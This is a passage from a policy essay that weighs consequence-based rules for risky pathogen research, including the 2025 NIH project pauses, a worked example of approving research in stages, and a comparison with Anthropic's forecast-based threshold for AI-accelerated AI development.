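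Judging by consequences also makes the rule harder to apply. Anyone can look up whether a virus is on a list, much as anyone can count the states of a Turing machine. But to decide whether an experiment has a substantial risk of making a virus more contagious, reviewers have to forecast what the experiment will do. Lipsitch, who had praised the 2024 rules for their clarity, was less happy with the new ones. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes him as saying that they could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". The order behind the new rules had drawn a similar complaint. In May 2025, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted experts' fears that the order's vague, broad wording would stop studies with little risk and large benefits.

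There is some evidence that such rules have held up fairly low-risk research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the US government paused 40 projects in 2025. About half were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some of the others were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen. Some of the paused projects may have been unsafe, but most were probably far less dangerous than a contagious form of H5N1.

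OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reprints an NIH statement on how the list was made. Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute identified every project that might meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function (dGOF) research, then removed those they judged not to be dangerous. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, told them to put the projects back, because the final decision belonged to a later stage. A defender of conservative tests could agree with Memoli, since removing false alarms is safe only if no real danger is ever removed with them, and nobody had established that the staff's judgement was that reliable. But the final decision then has to come soon, because a pause that lasts for a large part of a three-year grant harms the laboratory nearly as much as a refusal.

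Microbiologists have criticised the policy itself on similar grounds. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports the same worry among infectious disease experts. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she thought the policy was meant to "put a chill" on infectious disease research generally.

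The government replies that the policy leaves room for developing vaccines and other medical defences, and that reviewers should weigh such benefits against the risks. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director presents the explicit prohibition as a way to protect American lives. Better facilities would also not stop a dangerous result from spreading through a journal article. Still, the penalties probably make the rule block more safe work. A researcher who fails to recognise and report an unexpected danger can lose federal funding for up to five years, so researchers have good reason to declare anything doubtful.

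### Exploring in stages

A funder can also approve a small part of the research and wait for the results before approving more. In an invented example, a research direction has a 2% chance of being hazardous. The laboratory works in stages, each small enough to do no serious damage, and each stage reveals half of the hazards that are still hidden. The funder stops any project in which a hazard appears. The table shows the results for 10,000 such projects.

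| Clean stages so far | Projects still running | Hazardous ones among them | Chance that a running project is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| 1 | 9,900 | 100 | 1.01% |
| 2 | 9,850 | 50 | 0.51% |
| 3 | 9,825 | 25 | 0.25% |

In general, if the chance at the start is p, the chance after k clean stages is

p × (1/2)^k / (1 − p + p × (1/2)^k)

After three clean stages, the chance is about 0.25%. A funder with the 0.2% limit from the earlier example would have refused the whole project at the outset and should still withhold approval. A fourth clean stage would lower the chance to about 0.13%, giving the funder good grounds to approve work that looked too dangerous at first, even though no one had found a shortcut to its results.

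All of this assumes that each stage reveals half of the hidden hazards. If the danger appears in a single step without warning, the early stages reveal nothing, and the chance that a project is hazardous is still 2% after three clean stages, even though the funder has become more relaxed. Reality may be a mixture. Suppose 100 of the 200 hazards show themselves gradually, as in the table, and the other 100 appear only at full scale. After three clean stages, about 112 hazardous projects remain among some 9,900. The chance is then about 1.1%, more than four times the figure in the table, and further clean stages can never bring it below 1%.

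A research stage that reveals no danger is reassuring only to the extent that there is reason to think a danger would have appeared in it. That reason is strong for metal dust, which chemists can test in gram quantities, but weak for a germ that becomes contagious through a final mutation.

Stages also fail if the early ones produce the harmful knowledge. In the table, the laboratory discovers 175 of the 200 hazards during the first three stages. Stopping the projects then prevents 175 larger fires if the hazards are fires, but if they are recipes for scanner paint, the laboratory already has all 175. The funder would have to stop each project before the stage that produces the recipe, which requires the kind of forecast that the stages were supposed to make unnecessary.

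The 2026 biology policy adds a rule of this sort to its review of proposals. Researchers must keep checking their work, and if it might have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Halting could prevent a laboratory from growing more of a virus or making it more dangerous, but when the result itself is the danger, the rule can only limit who learns of it.

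### A threshold for expected capabilities

AI companies face a similar choice about when a rule should take effect. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI development, which applies if the company either observes or expects such a speed-up. In an amended filing for its stock market listing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

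A threshold that required the speed-up to be observed would apply only once it was under way, when people would have less time to prepare for the results. Including expected progress gives them more time, at the risk of preparing for something that never happens. The phrase "substantial risk" similarly lets the biology policy apply before an outcome occurs, while it can still be prevented.

Thresholds based on forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than thresholds based on measurements. A company that applies such a threshold to itself also makes the forecast that triggers it, so it has a motive to predict slow progress if the consequences are expensive. Anthropic's forecast went against that motive, but a rule shouldn't rely on companies doing so. The company could publish its forecast with a date and a number, so that others could later check whether it was right.
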